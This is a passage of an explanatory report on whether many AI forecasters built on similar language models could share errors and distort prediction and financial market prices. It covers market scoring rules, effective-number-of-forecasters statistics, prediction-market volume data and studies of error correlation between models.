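# Risks from many similar AI forecasters in prediction and financial markets

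## How does a market turn many beliefs into one price?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events, such as elections, interest-rate decisions or the weather, and the prices serve as forecasts. Stock and commodity markets also produce forecasts as a by-product, since a company's share price reflects what traders expect the company to earn. Trading combines what different people know into one price, a process economists call information aggregation. It works best when traders make different mistakes, because mistakes in opposite directions offset one another.

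Some traders now use AI forecasters, systems built on language models that estimate probabilities for future events or returns and may trade on those estimates. A few companies supply the leading language models. If AI forecasters built on those models make the same mistakes with the same overconfidence, traders' errors could stop offsetting one another, and prices could become less accurate or less stable. How serious this risk is depends on how prices form.

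### What the price of an event contract means

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a law firm's guide, gives the made-up example of a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on March 15, 2026. If someone buys the "yes" side for $0.75 and 10 inches fall, they receive $1, a profit of $0.25. The person on the "no" side loses the $0.25 they put up.

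The price works as a rough probability because anyone who disagrees with it can expect to profit. A trader who puts the chance of heavy snow at 85% values the contract at 85 cents and so expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying at 75 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 60% expects to gain 15 cents by taking the "no" side. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until the money on the two sides balances.

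*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews the dispute over how closely a market's price matches its traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 that if traders care only about expected profit and hold different beliefs, the price reveals only a range in which their average belief must lie. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that, under a standard assumption about attitudes to risk, the price equals the average belief, weighted by each trader's budget.

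Prices for distant events lean towards 50%, because an error of a given size offers a better return on the cheaper contract. When "yes" costs 20 cents and "no" costs 80, someone who buys "yes" can expect a 10% return if its price is two cents too low. If the price is two cents too high, someone who buys "no" can expect only 2.5%, and may do better with a savings account if the event is two years off. Traders are therefore readier to buy the cheaper contract, which pushes its price up. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found this lean in more than 500,000 transactions on Intrade, a former exchange. Prices for events close at hand have a good record. Maresca recounts that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, came closer to the result than opinion polls did 74% of the time, in a comparison with 964 polls over five US presidential elections.

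### Order books and automated market makers

Most trading runs through an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The most popular prediction markets use order books, according to Gensyn's *LMSR (Logarithmic Market Scoring Rule)*, a page promoting a platform of a different design. Suppose the book holds 100 contracts for sale at 76 cents and 200 more at 78 cents. A buyer who wants 300 at once takes them all and pays about 77.3 cents on average, and the next buyer faces a higher price. An order's price impact is how much it moves the price. A market has high liquidity when people can trade a lot without moving the price much.

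An order book needs both buyers and sellers, and a market on an obscure question may have hardly any. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, explain that such a market can fail because traders stay away when few others are there, and because posting an offer reveals what a trader knows with little chance of gain. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, argued for using an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, trades with anyone, and adjusts the price by a formula after each trade. Even a single informed trader can then move the price. A sponsor covers the program's losses, in effect paying for the forecast.

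Hanson's best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule. Let q_i be the number of shares that traders hold in outcome i, where each share pays $1 if that outcome occurs. The program keeps track of a cost function:

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(q_i / b))

A trade that changes the holdings from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i is the slope of the cost function:

p_i = exp(q_i / b) / Σ exp(q_j / b)

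The prices always add up to 1. The sponsor picks the constant b, which sets the liquidity.

With b = 100 and no trades yet on a yes-or-no question, both prices are 0.50. A trader who believes the chance of "yes" is 80% can raise its price to 0.80 by buying q shares, where exp(q/100) = 4. This gives q = 100 ln 4, or about 139 shares, which cost 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2, or about $92. If the event happens, the shares pay about $139, for a profit of about $47. If it does not, the trader loses the $92.

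A trader with that belief expects a profit of about $19. Stopping early at 0.70 would reduce the expected profit to $17, and going on to 0.90 would reduce it to $15. Economists call the rule "proper" because traders maximize their expected profit by moving the price to exactly what they believe. The sponsor of a market with N outcomes can lose at most b ln N, which is $69 here. Raising b to 1,000 would multiply that maximum loss by ten, and a trader would then need about $916 to make the same move.

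The formula does not depend on whether the trader is right, so a $92 trade based on a mistaken belief moves the price just as far as one based on a correct belief. The error lasts until someone who knows better trades against it.

### Why independent errors cancel and shared errors stay

The classic argument for trusting prices comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek, an economist arguing against central planning, held that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. It is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows of a half-empty vessel. In his main example, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and users all over the world economise without knowing the cause. They need to know only that tin has become scarcer, and they can learn that from the price.

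That argument is about spreading knowledge, and it does not by itself explain why a price should be accurate when every trader is partly wrong. The usual reference on that question is a set of classroom experiments, published in 1987, in which the finance professor Jack Treynor asked students to guess the number of beans in a jar. In one class, the jar held 850 beans and the average of 56 guesses was 871 (Mind Matters, 2020). Only one student came closer. Treynor attributed the average's accuracy to the students' lack of training in any "correct" method, which left their errors mostly independent.

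Treynor then told the students that there was air space at the top of the jar and that its walls were thinner than usual. *Against the ‘Wisdom of Crowds’* (Wei, Wermers and Yao, 2016) points out that this information should, if anything, have helped. The averages got much worse because every student corrected in the same direction, and too far. Novel Investor's *Jelly Beans and the Importance of Independent Thinking* puts the new error at about four times the old one.

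Each person's error is the sum of a part s that everyone shares and a part e that is that person's own. When n guesses are averaged, the contribution of the individual parts shrinks by a factor of the square root of n, but s does not shrink. If the individual part is typically 30 beans and the shared part is 10, the individual parts contribute about 3 beans to the error of the average with 100 guessers and 0.3 with 10,000, while the shared part contributes 10 in both cases. Statisticians summarize this with the effective number of forecasters, which can be small even for a large crowd. It is the number of fully independent forecasters whose average would be as reliable as that of the actual, correlated group.

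People can share an error without talking to each other or taking the same advice. A 2018 study by Albert Kao and colleagues, described in Science 2.0's *The wisdom of crowds now with even more wisdom*, found that people guessing the number of objects in a jar tend to guess too low. The bias seems to come from how people judge large numbers, so adding more people does not remove it. AI forecasters built on the same language model could have a similar problem even if they never exchange a message.

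### When private information reaches the price

Traders in a market can watch the price and learn from it, unlike people polled separately on the number of beans in a jar. Laboratory experiments can test how well this works because the experimenter knows the true value and what each trader has been told. The standard design comes from *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988).

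In one version, an asset is worth 50, 240 or 490 francs, a laboratory currency, with equal chances. Suppose the true value is 50. The experimenters tell half the traders "not 240" and the other half "not 490". Traders need both hints to identify the value, but each has only one. A trader who hears "not 240" and ignores everyone else will value the asset at 270, the average of 50 and 490. If traders act only on their own hints, the price goes to about 270. If they also work out from the bidding what the others know, it falls to 50.

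Plott and Sunder ran three series of such markets, and in two of them prices behaved as though traders had pooled their information. Economists often cite this result as proof that markets aggregate information, but it rested on very few sessions. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated the two successful series with 144 participants and four times as much data, and could not reproduce the finding. They then tried a new combination, in which each possible outcome had its own contract and that contract paid every trader the same amount. In all eight sessions, prices came closer to the value based on everyone's pooled information than to the value traders would reach using only their own hints.

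This is encouraging for prediction markets, since most event contracts have both features. But the fit was loose in some sessions. Prices missed the pooled-information value by less than one franc on average in one session and by 108 in another. Corgnet and colleagues ask for an independent replication before anyone relies on the result.

Other experiments had mixed results. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, split the hints between two markets connected only by traders who had no hints of their own. Prices in both markets still came to reflect the true state once participants had some experience. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2024), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, found that markets aggregated information less well when traders had only vague probabilities. A cautious trader whose range of plausible values already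 includes the current price has no reason to move it, so the price doesn't reflect that trader's information and can stay where it opened.

The most direct measurement comes from *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?* (Page and Siemroth, 2021), which estimated that prices in a large set of experimental markets reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. *Overweighting of public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2020) found that releasing a public signal made prices less informative. Traders sought less information of their own and gave the public signal too much weight. AI forecasters that all read the same news might push prices the same way, but these experiments used human traders and did not test that.

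### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who gives the long-run chance of rain as the forecast for every day will be well calibrated but won't distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it isn't.

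Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the outcomes justify. For example, a forecaster who assigns a 95% probability to events that happen 70% of the time is overconfident.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% scores 0.21 on average. An overconfident forecaster who always says 95% scores about 0.27, which is worse than always saying 50%.

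Only a long run of questions can separate bad calibration from bad luck. Galanis and colleagues discuss a prediction market on the 2016 Brexit referendum that closed with a 15% chance of "leave". "Leave" won, so the forecast had a squared error of 0.72, which is very poor. But even if a market is well calibrated, events it gives a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

### Wrong prices and unstable prices

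Similar AI forecasters might do harm by making prices stay wrong (poor aggregation) or by making them move suddenly for no good reason (instability). Some sudden moves are justified. For example, Hong Kong shares plunged in June 1989 after the Chinese government crushed the student protests, and investors had good reason to think the companies' prospects had changed.

A market can aggregate information poorly without being very volatile. *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022) reports laboratory markets in which prices had zero correlation with the true values but were not very volatile. The traders had formed their own norms about what the asset should cost.

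Outside the laboratory, such errors are hard to find. Summers (1986) argued that the statistical tests economists used on stock prices could not rule out large and frequent departures from rational value. He added that because these errors are hard to detect, speculators are also unlikely to trade them away. Event contracts are easier to check because, unlike shares, each one settles at $1 or nothing on a known date, and anyone can then score the earlier prices.

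Instability depends more on what traders do at the same moment. In the earlier example, the automated market maker has b = 100 and a price of 0.50. If ten trading programs each place one order for 50 shares without checking the price again, the price ends at 0.50 when five buy and five sell, but falls below one cent when all ten sell.

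## How much do AI forecasters trade today?

How far a group of similar trading programs can push a price depends on how much money other traders bring to the same market. In October 2026, event contracts with a total face value of about $121 billion changed hands on US prediction markets, up from about $74 billion in September, though traders put much less money than that at risk. Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), handled about $98 billion of the October total, and Polymarket US, the American arm of Polymarket, handled about $15 billion. AI forecasters' share of this trading is far harder to establish than the total.

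### What the volume figures count

The October figures appeared in an investment newsletter article, *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026), which credits them to DeFi Rate, a site that compiles data from Kalshi's public feed. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume*, the total counts each contract at the $1 it might pay, whatever the trader paid for it, so someone who spends $10 on contracts at 10 cents each adds $100 to volume.

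DeFi Rate's page is unclear about how it counts trading volume. One line describes counting contracts at the price paid, and another describes Kalshi recording both sides of each trade separately, which would double the total. Neither seems to apply to the monthly figures. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* counts each contract once, at $1, and gives about $24 billion for April 2026 on Kalshi and Polymarket's international exchange together. Subtracting Polymarket's $9 billion leaves about $15 billion for Kalshi, close to DeFi Rate's $14.8 billion. Other trackers' totals differ widely. DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?* gives only $5.4 billion for Kalshi in the same month, so totals from different trackers should not be mixed.

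Counting volume at face value inflates cheap contracts the most, and many of those on Kalshi are parlays, which pay only if several things all happen. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that long-shot parlays made up 38% of volume on a record $3.01 billion day in September, with just $4.1 million staked on them. Each dollar staked therefore counted as about $280 of volume. Parlays of all kinds accounted for about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion in third-quarter volume, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). Pew Research Center compares its April total with the $14 billion a month that Americans wagered through legal sportsbooks in 2025, but the two are not in the same units because the sportsbook figure is money staked.

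Open interest, the value of contracts that traders still hold, is a better guide to the money at risk than trading volume. Holloway and Hackett, in *Charts*, put it at a record $1.48 billion in mid-June 2026, around the time weekly volume first passed $10 billion.

Most of the trading is also on subjects far from the economic and political questions people usually want forecast. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) cites data showing that sports and combination contracts made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, 2026, while finance and economics made up less than 1%. One percent of October's volume would be less than $1 billion of face value, spread over many contracts. DefiLlama found that Polymarket's busiest contract over 30 days in late summer, on the Federal Reserve leaving interest rates unchanged, had a volume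 of $15.3 million. A few well-funded traders who share a mistake could matter in a market of that size, even if their trades were a tiny share of the national total.

### From a question to an order

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies of trading systems that use language models and describes a common loop of four stages: perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the Federal Reserve cuts rates at its next meeting, and "yes" costs 55 cents. In the perception stage, a trading program collects the contract's wording, the offers in the order book and recent news on inflation. It adds notes from its memory of earlier trades. A language model reads this material and estimates the chance of a cut at 62%. In the execution stage, ordinary code checks that the seven-cent gap between the estimate and the price exceeds fees and a safety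 margin, limits the stake, and sends an order to buy at up to, say, 57 cents. The program then stores the result in memory.

The language model in a trading agent may supply only the probability estimate, such as 62%. The programmer chooses the news feed, the safety margin and the maximum stake, so two agents built on the same model can trade quite differently. They are still likely to start from similar probabilities if they read similar news.

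Good results in research papers are a poor guide to how much such systems earn or trade. Xia and colleagues found 80 studies that tested a system's actions on past data, in simulations or in live markets. Only 47 reported accounting for trading costs, and only 50 reported keeping the test period properly separate in time from the data used to build the system. Without that separation, a system can appear to predict events that were already covered by that data.

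Brokers have started to sell simpler versions to the public. In September 2026 the investing app Public began letting customers use AI agents to trade Kalshi contracts, or to use Kalshi prices as a signal for the rest of their portfolio. A customer tells the app's AI what they want, and the AI turns the request into rules and shows them as a visual plan (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Once the customer approves the plan, it runs as fixed code and can't trade outside the chosen conditions. For example, a rule might sell a bond fund when the odds of a rate rise pass a certain level.

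An agent of this kind does not have to forecast anything. The language model drafts the rule, and the market price triggers it. This limits the damage from a model's bad judgment at the time of the trade. But if many customers make the same request and the AI suggests the same trigger level to all of them, their orders will still arrive together.

Professional investors are using the prices in similar ways. The asset manager Franklin Templeton told Chernikova that it does not bet on events but feeds prediction-market data into its own AI analyst, which contributes to its investment views. A wrong price on Kalshi could therefore affect portfolios that hold no event contracts. AQR Capital Management, a hedge fund firm known for computer-driven strategies, said it was exploring whether its models were suited to trading prediction markets directly. Kalshi's head of institutional business said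 the hedge funds that have joined or are preparing to join manage over a trillion dollars in total. That figure covers everything they manage, so it can't be used to estimate how much they will trade on Kalshi.

### How many of the traders are bots?

Many trading bots don't forecast events. If "yes" costs 45 cents on one exchange and "no" on the same question costs 52 cents on another, a bot can buy both for 97 cents and be certain of receiving $1. This is arbitrage, which requires speed and correct code. An AI forecaster buys because its estimate of an event's probability differs from the one implied by the price, so errors in its estimate affect the price.

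Researchers have built large datasets from Polymarket's public trading records. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million wallets (Polymarket accounts) between November 2022 and March 2026, an average of about 237 trades per wallet. One person may use several wallets, and several people may share one. According to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026), the raw records show both sides of each match, so a simple sum counts every trade twice. The paper's corrected total is $28.41 billion from January 2024 to March 2026.

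In markets on the 2026 midterm elections, 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of trading volume, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). Automated trading would produce that pattern, but so would a few rich gamblers or professional firms trading by hand.

Some markets show clearer signs of automated trading. DefiLlama left two markets out of a ranking of the busiest because their trades averaged less than two cents, which it took as a sign of automated activity. One of them, on the Ukrainian football club Shakhtar Donetsk, had 4.52 million trades in 30 days. Kalshi's most popular product over the same period was a contract on whether Bitcoin would rise or fall in the next 15 minutes, with 70.1 million trades across 2,845 separate markets, or about 27 trades a second. A language model that takes several seconds to reason would struggle to compete at that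 speed, so any bots there are more likely to be simple programs.

According to Kalshi figures reported by Chernikova, institutions traded $26.3 billion through 822 accounts in October 2026, up from $622.7 million in April. These figures exclude market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell. If Kalshi counted these trades the way DeFi Rate does, institutions made up about 27% of its October volume. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that institutions on these platforms fall into three groups. Some make markets and try to keep their books balanced, some take the other side of parlays on request, and some bet against small traders' habits, such as overpaying for long shots. A firm can do any of this with conventional statistics.

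In *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*, Gouker (2026) reports a preliminary finding by New York City Council investigators that net losses fell disproportionately on individual accounts rather than institutional ones. Institutions may well have better software, but they also have better data, lower costs and more experience.

None of these counts shows what share of trading AI forecasters do. A trade record lists an account, a price and a quantity, but not whether a person, a simple program or a language model made the decision. Anyone who cites a percentage for "AI trading" on Kalshi or Polymarket should be able to explain how they distinguished the three.

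### What outages reveal

When an AI service fails, traders who depend on it have to stop or find a substitute. Outages usually have nothing to do with market news, so a change in trading during one is probably due to losing the AI. Researchers can use this to estimate how much traders rely on AI without knowing who uses it.

*AIDA* (2026) applies the idea to automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on Base, a cheaper network built on top of it. It combines a registry of 5,868 AI outages at 30 providers with about 5 million Ethereum transactions by traders who profit from price gaps (arbitrage), from forced sales of borrowers' collateral, or from placing orders around other people's. During outages, fewer new trading programs appeared, but existing ones kept running and arbitrage trading did not change.

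These bots seem to need a language model when someone writes them, but not when they trade. This fits with the number of active arbitrage addresses quadrupling between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, as AI made coding cheaper. But the strategies in this study require no view about future events, and it did not cover prediction markets, so the result does not show that AI forecasters are rare on Polymarket.

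Evidence from the stock market suggests more day-to-day dependence. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), who compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with other times. Volume dropped markedly during outages. The drop was largest for companies with recent news and those with many short-term institutional shareholders, as you would expect if investors were using ChatGPT to interpret announcements.

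The drop in volume reflects both people waiting for AI to help with their reading and any trading that AI does by itself. It would exclude investors who switched to a rival chatbot but include those who merely traded an hour later. Still, it means that errors in a popular chatbot could affect prices through people who place every order themselves, and a count of bots would not include these people.

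### Can AI forecasters beat the market?

If AI forecasters were more accurate than market prices, their trades would on the whole correct mistakes. Halldórsson's February 2026 master's thesis, *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, tested several models against Polymarket. Halldórsson gave the models questions from live markets along with recent news, and compared their probabilities with the market price at the same moment, mainly by Brier score. The market was more accurate than every model and than averages of the models. It also came out ahead under different prompts, at different stages of a market's life, and in both busy and quiet markets.

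A forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still make money, as long as its forecasts contain information the price does not reflect. Halldórsson tested for this by fitting a formula that blended the models' forecasts with the market's. The blend matched the market's accuracy in some cases but failed on new questions under realistic conditions. In this test, the models' forecasts added little information that traders did not already have.

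Developers have released stronger models since then, so the size of the gap is out of date. Halldórsson also treats the market price as a measure of human forecasting, but some of the traders behind that price may have been using language models.

### The case that AI traders help

Even questions of serious commercial interest can fail to attract traders. The broker Greenlight Commodities told Chernikova that it first offered Kalshi contracts to its power and gas clients, expecting a small trial trade on something like weekly gas storage data, but none of them made one. In April 2026 an environmental hedge fund finally used a contract on California's carbon allowance auction. Greenlight arranged the deal and Jump Trading supplied the liquidity.

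AI forecasters could fill that gap because they cost little to run. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in a 2024 essay that AI could make markets informative even with $10 of trading. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who thinks the chance of an event is 80% when the automated market maker quotes 50% expects to gain about 0.19 times b, the constant that sets liquidity. If forming that opinion takes $50 of an expert's time, b must be about 260 to make the work worthwhile, and the sponsor could lose up to $180. If an AI forecaster can do the same work for 50 cents, b can be 2.6, and the sponsor can lose at most $1.80. A city or a charity could then afford to ask thousands of questions.

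A market this cheap to run can also be misled for little money. With the liquidity parameter b at 2.6, moving the price from 50% to 80% costs about $2.40. If the move is a mistake, a second copy of the same model probably won't correct it. The sponsor would then be paying for a single model's opinion, which it could have gotten by asking the model directly.

Halldórsson's results also count against the optimistic view, since prices beat the models even in Polymarket's quieter markets, where AI should have had its best chance. But those markets still had some traders, and a mediocre forecast may be better than none on a question that nobody trades. Cheng, Lin and Zhao give the optimistic view some support. They found that trading with AI's help made stock prices more informative in the long run.

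### Which companies' models do traders use?

*AIDA* covers 17 companies that develop the underlying models, but this list does not show how much of the trading depends on each. The available figures mostly describe use by the general public. For example, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), which studies the risk that AI financial advisers make their customers sell at the same time, cites chatbot market shares for September 2026 from the web-analytics firm StatCounter.

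Such shares are a weak measure of how much trading relies on each company's model. They include people who use a chatbot to plan a holiday as well as people who use one to price a contract, and they can miss programs that connect to a model directly. They also ignore how much each user trades. Suppose that 90 traders with $1,000 each use one company's model, and 10 traders with $100,000 each use another's. The first company has 90% of the users, but the second has about 92% of the money. A broker's app might use a third company's model, and its customers may not know which model it is.

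Measuring concentration properly would require matching trading accounts to models and weighting them by money. Even then, a market split evenly among five companies would be no safer than one that relied on a single company if the five companies' models tended to be wrong about the same things.

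## Do AI forecasters make the same mistakes?

In most tests so far, AI forecasters tend to be wrong about the same questions, even when they run on models from different companies. The strength of this tendency depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Some of the highest figures partly reflect luck, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster look wrong at once.

### How many independent forecasters is a group worth?

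Suppose N forecasters have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same error correlation, r. The error of their average forecast then has the variance

(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The first factor is the benefit of averaging when errors are independent, and the second is the penalty for correlation. A group of M fully independent forecasters would have an average with variance σ²/M. Setting the two variances equal and solving for M gives the effective number of forecasters:

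N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.70, ten agents are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.37, independent forecasters. Adding 990 more agents raises this only to 1.43.

| Error correlation | Worth of 10 forecasters | Worth of 1,000 forecasters | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

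The formula misses shared errors that are the same on every question, because a correlation depends on how errors vary around their average. If every agent put every probability ten points too high, r would not change, but the market price could be too high. Researchers therefore need to check the average error separately. The formula also counts every forecaster equally, whereas a market gives more weight to those who trade more money.

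### Ten copies of one model in a market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured r for copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The copies traded through an automated market maker using the logarithmic market scoring rule with b = 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer.

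Each agent started with $100. Over three rounds, the agents took turns in random order. On its turn, an agent saw the current price, picked an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence exceeded that answer's price, it staked a share of its money equal to the gap, so an agent that was 90% confident at a price of 0.60 staked 30%. Winnings carried over through 50 questions, which gave agents with a good record more influence.

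The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70. The ten-agent market was right on 67.6% of questions, against 70.2% for one agent working alone. That gap is within the market's 5.2-point margin of error, and two other ten-agent runs scored 68.0% and 70.4%. The paper also reports 67.6% for a market in which one of the ten agents was told to bet against the truth, so it is unclear which market the figure describes. Ten agents did no better than one, but these results do not show that trading made the forecasts worse.

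Adding agents did not help either. Accuracy was 67.6% with 5 agents, 68.0% with 10, 66.0% with 20 and 69.6% with 40, and the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

Using different models helped more. Begin and colleagues compared Llama with three other small models, Qwen2.5, Mistral and GLM-4. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents that each run on a different model are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. If the ten were instead five copies each of two models, with a correlation of 0.6 among copies and 0.4 between the models, they would be equivalent to about 1.9.

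### How training makes models alike

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Many also add preference optimization, which trains the model to favor the better of two answers to the same request. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this step.

The clearest results come from Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. Preference optimization raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter one. A third pair showed a larger increase, from 0.18 to 0.64. But the earlier model in that pair was right only 54.3% of the time, and a model that mostly guesses will make scattered errors, which lowers the correlation.

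Begin and colleagues attribute the increase to preference optimization, which they say concentrates a model's answers on the type it learned to favor, so separate runs give the same answer more often. A model can become more accurate as it becomes more consistent. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1% in the same step, while ten copies of it went from being equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters to about 1.3.

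Preference optimization is also not the only cause. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.36 without any fine-tuning, presumably because copies learned the same things from the same text.

The researchers tried several ways to make the agents differ:

- Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9%.
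- Giving each agent its own temperature cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.45 and cost 4.4 points of accuracy.
- Giving each agent a role, such as skeptic or domain expert, cut it from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% against 70.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

None of these made ten agents worth more than about two independent forecasters without hurting accuracy.

The study's main limits are that its models were far smaller than the leading ones and that its agents answered trivia instead of forecasting events. Questions about popular misconceptions probably also raise the correlation, since many models will have been trained on the same false claims. But an advantage of trivia is that the right answer is fixed, so a wrong answer is a mistake and not just bad luck.

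### The same wrong answers across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes on a much larger scale. They used published answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Counting only these cases matters because two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

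Among 71 models on a leaderboard called Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. These comparisons overstate the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would cluster on them too.

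Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. On the second leaderboard, each of these factors added about seven percentage points to the agreement rate. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. So if traders all move to the best models, they may lose diversity even while using several suppliers. In one unusual case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

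### Three companies' models on real forecasting questions

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasts from three older models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The test used 568 yes-or-no questions that had closed between 2019 and 2025 on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events without trading. Each model received a question's title and background text but no news.

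Spiro defined an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The models' errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77. Because some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, Spiro repeated the test without the 154 questions on which all three models were right and nearly certain. The average correlation was then 0.78.

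Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, which is closer to the most that any number of such models could be worth. All three also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and a correlation does not measure this kind of shared error.

### How much of the correlation is luck?

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 50% has given the best possible answer, but the error by Spiro's measure is still −0.5 if the event happens and +0.5 if it does not. The outcome shifts every other forecaster's error on that question in the same direction. This randomness makes errors look shared even when no two forecasters have made the same mistake.

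Let the true chance be π and the outcome o. Two forecasters say π + a and π + b, where a and b are independent mistakes with variance s². Their errors are (π − o) + a and (π − o) + b. The shared part, π − o, has variance π(1 − π), so

r = π(1 − π) / (π(1 − π) + s²)

With π = 0.5 and mistakes of about ten percentage points (s = 0.1), r is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. For a thousand such forecasters, the formula would give an effective number barely above one, even though their mistakes would cancel almost perfectly and their average would be very close to the true 50%. If each forecaster's typical mistake shrank to five points, r would rise to 0.99. Correlation could therefore rise just because models are getting better.

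However, chance doesn't explain all of Spiro's 0.77. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, while the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. The crowd's score includes bad luck and the crowd's mistakes, so luck can account for at most about 0.084 of each model's score. Roughly half of the models' squared error must come from something other than luck.

The models share roughly half of the rest. After removing their average lean towards "yes", the variance of their errors is about 0.163. If luck accounts for the full 0.084, the correlation of 0.77 between their errors implies that shared mistakes account for about 0.041 and each model's own mistakes for about 0.037. The correlation between the mistakes themselves is then a little over 0.5, so the three models are equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. This assumes that the models' departures from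 the crowd's forecast are unrelated to the crowd's own errors, which may not be quite true.

Some of those shared mistakes may come from the models' lack of recent news. If a company canceled its stock market listing a week before a question closed, the crowd could react but the models could not, and all three models would be wrong in the same direction. A trading agent that searches the web might avoid this.

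Missing news probably doesn't fully explain the models' errors. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven compared each model's forecasts with the market's prices on the date the model's training data ended, when traders had little news the model lacked. The market was still much more accurate.

### Measuring mistakes against a benchmark

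A better method is to subtract a strong benchmark forecast, made at the same moment, from each model's forecast, instead of subtracting the outcome. If a heavily traded market puts an event at 40% and two models forecast 55% and 60%, they are 15 and 20 points above the market whether or not the event happens. The correlation of these gaps over many questions shows whether the models deviate from the benchmark in the same direction.

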